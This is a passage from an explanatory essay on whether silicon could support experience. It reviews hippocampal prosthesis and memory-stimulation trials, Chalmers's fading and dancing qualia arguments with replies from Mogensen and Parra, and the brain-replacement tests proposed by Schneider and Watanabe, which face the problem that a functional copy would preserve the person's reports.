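Here *u* is the effect of the incoming signals, *a* is the after-effect of the cell's own recent firing, and *ε* is random noise. The cell fires when their sum, *w*, reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the noise is zero, an input of 1.2 makes a rested cell fire. Just after the cell has fired, *a* might be −0.5, so the same input gives only 0.7 and the cell stays silent. The model reproduces the timing of a neuron's firing but not its chemistry.

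The researchers used a drug to block the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats, then tested the animals on a memory task. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, reports a success rate of over 90 per cent with the chip and under 50 per cent without it. For that task, the chip's predictions of firing times were enough to replace the blocked connection.

The human trials have not replaced any neurons. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. Short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 per cent, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The trial had only eight patients, and Mo, Zhao and colleagues caution in *Integrating neural decoding,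 memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) that nobody has yet established how far the result generalises.

In a later trial, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of content. They recorded brain activity from 14 people with epilepsy who were looking at images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. From each person's recordings, they computed a fixed stimulation pattern for each category, then applied it while the person looked at new images. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, participants rated how familiar the images seemed.

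| Stimulation, compared with none | Better memory | Worse memory | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for the same category as the image | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Pattern for a different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

Each entry counts combinations of one person and one category, out of a total of 67. If each comparison used the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about three significant results in each row. The gains from matching patterns all came from people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, which is encouraging. But each person had only six or seven matching trials per category, and Roeder and colleagues estimated the statistical power at about 10 per cent, so the trial would usually have missed a real effect.

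It is also unclear how much the content of the patterns matters. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* suggests that this kind of stimulation may help because it never exceeds 20 pulses a second, whereas faster stimulation of the hippocampus tends to impair memory. The poor results from random pulses in five of Roeder's patients suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. As of May 2026, *Advances in neuroprostheses* still described memory devices as "largely exploratory".

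Even a complete artificial hippocampus would provide little evidence about what experience depends on. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of both of Henry Molaison's hippocampi, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He could still see, talk and feel pain, so the hippocampus does not seem to be necessary for experience.

| Case | What the new material took over | What stayed biological |
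|---|---|---|
| Rat smell neurons | Detecting odours | Everything, including the new cells |
| Human organoids | Nothing | Everything, including the new cells |
| Cochlear and retinal implants | Turning sound or light into nerve signals | The nerve and the whole brain |
| Hippocampal chip in rats | One connection within the hippocampus | The cells on both sides of it and the rest of the brain |
| Hippocampal stimulation in people | Nothing | The whole brain |

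### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers imagined continuing such replacements until no neurons remained. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he used the idea to argue that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. Philosophers use "qualia" to mean what experiences are like.

The fading qualia argument concerns the presence of experience:

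1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person's brain would have no experience.
2. Surgeons turn the person into that copy by replacing neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish all at once or fade.
4. It is implausible that replacing a single neuron could switch off a vivid experience.
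5. If experience fades, there is a stage at which the person sees only a pale pink where they used to see bright red. They still insist that they see bright red, and they are thinking as clearly as ever.
6. It is implausible that a clear-thinking person could be so wrong about their own experience. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false.

People with Anton's syndrome do make errors of this kind. They are blind after damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their thinking is also impaired. They invent descriptions of the room and bump into furniture, whereas the person with the chips describes the room correctly and walks around it without trouble. Anton's syndrome shows that sincere reports can be badly wrong, but not that they can be wrong while everything else works normally.

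Andreas Mogensen argued in 2024 that we can resist the argument by questioning step 3. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, so that in some cases there is no fact about whether a system is conscious, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He also assumes that the brain activity behind consciousness has a holistic structure.

Suppose the surgery takes 100 steps. The person might be clearly conscious up to step 40 and clearly not conscious after step 60, with no fact of the matter in between. The person's reports of vivid colour would then be true up to step 40, and after step 60 there would be no conscious person to be mistaken. At no step would there definitely be a conscious person who is wrong about a faded experience, and no single neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none.

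Holism matters because without it the experience might disappear piece by piece. The person could then lose all experience of colour while still hearing normally, and so be conscious but badly mistaken after all. Mogensen considers his reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his reply. He claims only that we should be less confident in Chalmers's argument, not that silicon cannot be conscious.

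The dancing qualia argument concerns what the silicon copy's experiences would be like. Suppose the copy would see blue where the person sees red. Then two stages between the brain and the copy must differ only in a small region but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that region beside the living one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person would notice nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the experienced colour would stay the same.

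Together, the two arguments address both parts of P4, the move to a new material and the move from the character of experience to its presence, without relying on evidence from ferrets or Braille readers. Both depend on the claim that a person who thinks clearly and pays attention cannot be radically wrong about what they are experiencing. No experiment has tested that claim under the conditions Chalmers describes.

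### Whether a chip could match a neuron

The surgery Chalmers imagines requires a chip that can do everything relevant that a neuron does. *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal* (Benitez, Pennartz and Senn, 2023) reports Thomas Fuchs's objection that computer chips are too unlike neurons for surgeons to faithfully replace even the first neuron.

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, gives a more detailed version of this argument. Neurons affect one another through the brain's electric field as well as through their connections, and a chip that copied only the connections would leave out the field's influence. Engineers could simulate the field, but Parra argues, as Cao does, that a simulation that ran too slowly would not have the same effects. Parra adds that quantum processes contribute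 to everything a neuron does, and that simulating some systems in enough detail would take longer than the age of the universe.

Mitchell Porter, who is sympathetic to quantum theories of consciousness, replied to Parra that these details only call for a finer simulation and do not challenge the computational theory of mind. Derek Shiller argued that if experience consists of quantum events, those events should help explain why people believe they have experiences, but they have no obvious way to influence beliefs so precisely.

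The hippocampal chip experiment shows that rats can still perform a task without most of this detail, but not that a brain could work without it everywhere. Chalmers's argument requires a match at the level of the individual neuron. Benitez and colleagues think engineers could get much closer to this with neuromorphic chips, whose artificial neurons send spikes and change the strength of their connections as they learn. They imagine implanting such a chip in a child with a brain disorder, where it would learn to support speech and movement as the child grew up, and later using it as the model for a robot's brain. But they concede that nobody could tell from outside whether artificial neurons that reproduced what neurons do also reproduced what experience is like.

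### Schneider's chip test and Watanabe's second hemisphere

Two proposals try to avoid this problem by having the subject check their own experience. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a patient who stays awake while surgeons substitute a chip for a part of the brain that supports consciousness. The patient then says whether anything has changed. If they have lost part of their experience, such as vision, the chip has failed and engineers can try another design. Schneider would count a success as evidence that the chip's material can support experience, while the failure of every design would be a reason to doubt it.

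Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes a larger replacement in *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022). Each hemisphere of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, and a thick bundle of fibres, the corpus callosum, joins the hemispheres. Watanabe would connect an artificial hemisphere to a living one through electrodes at the cut end of these fibres. A person with only a living left hemisphere should see only the right half of a scene. If the person also saw the left half, as part of a single view, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere had its own experience, which had merged with that of the living one.

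He bases this on people whose corpus callosum was cut to treat epilepsy. Their hemispheres seem to see separately, which suggests to him that each can support visual experience on its own. He also thinks the corpus callosum carries too little detail for one hemisphere to construct the other's half of the scene.

No one has carried out either test. The necessary chips do not exist, and a surgeon would need a strong medical reason to remove working brain tissue.

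### The problem of preserved reports

Better engineering would not remove the main difficulty. When a person says "I can still see", a chain of events runs from the visual parts of the brain to the muscles of speech. If the chip sends out the same signals as the tissue it replaced, the person will say the same thing whether or not the chip supports any experience.

| | What the person says if silicon can support experience | What the person says if it cannot |
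|---|---|---|
| The chip does all that the neurons did | Nothing has changed | Nothing has changed |
| The chip does something different | Something may have changed | Something may have changed |

A reported loss of experience is as ambiguous as a report that nothing has changed. A person with a cochlear implant notices that voices sound robotic, but this can be explained by the different signal the implant sends to the nerve, without assuming that silicon itself affects experience. Switching the living tissue back on and asking the person to compare would not help either, because a chip that sent the same signals as the tissue would have left the person with the same memories.

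David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) say that Schneider's test has an "audience problem". People who already trust a functional copy's reports hardly need the test, and anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience has the same reason to doubt what the patient says afterwards.

Benitez and colleagues also propose checking the machine for circuits that perform the same functions as those associated with consciousness in mammals. This would identify a chatbot that had only learned to talk like a conscious person, but not a chip that had all the right circuits and no experience, because the check only covers what the circuits do.

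The chip test could still show which properties of neurons matter to function, if careful designs kept causing losses and engineers could trace each loss to something the chip failed to do. They might even find that silicon cannot provide some of these properties, as Fuchs and Parra expect. But the test could not show whether a chip that provided all of them would have experiences.

Watanabe's plan has the same problem, even though a living hemisphere does the reporting. An artificial hemisphere that worked properly would send the same signals across the corpus callosum whether or not it was conscious, so the living hemisphere would still describe the left half of the scene. Watanabe can answer that if the artificial hemisphere were not conscious, the person would be claiming to see a detailed scene that no part of them experienced. Chalmers finds that kind of error implausible, so someone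 who thinks the person with the chips could make it has no reason to trust the person with the artificial hemisphere.
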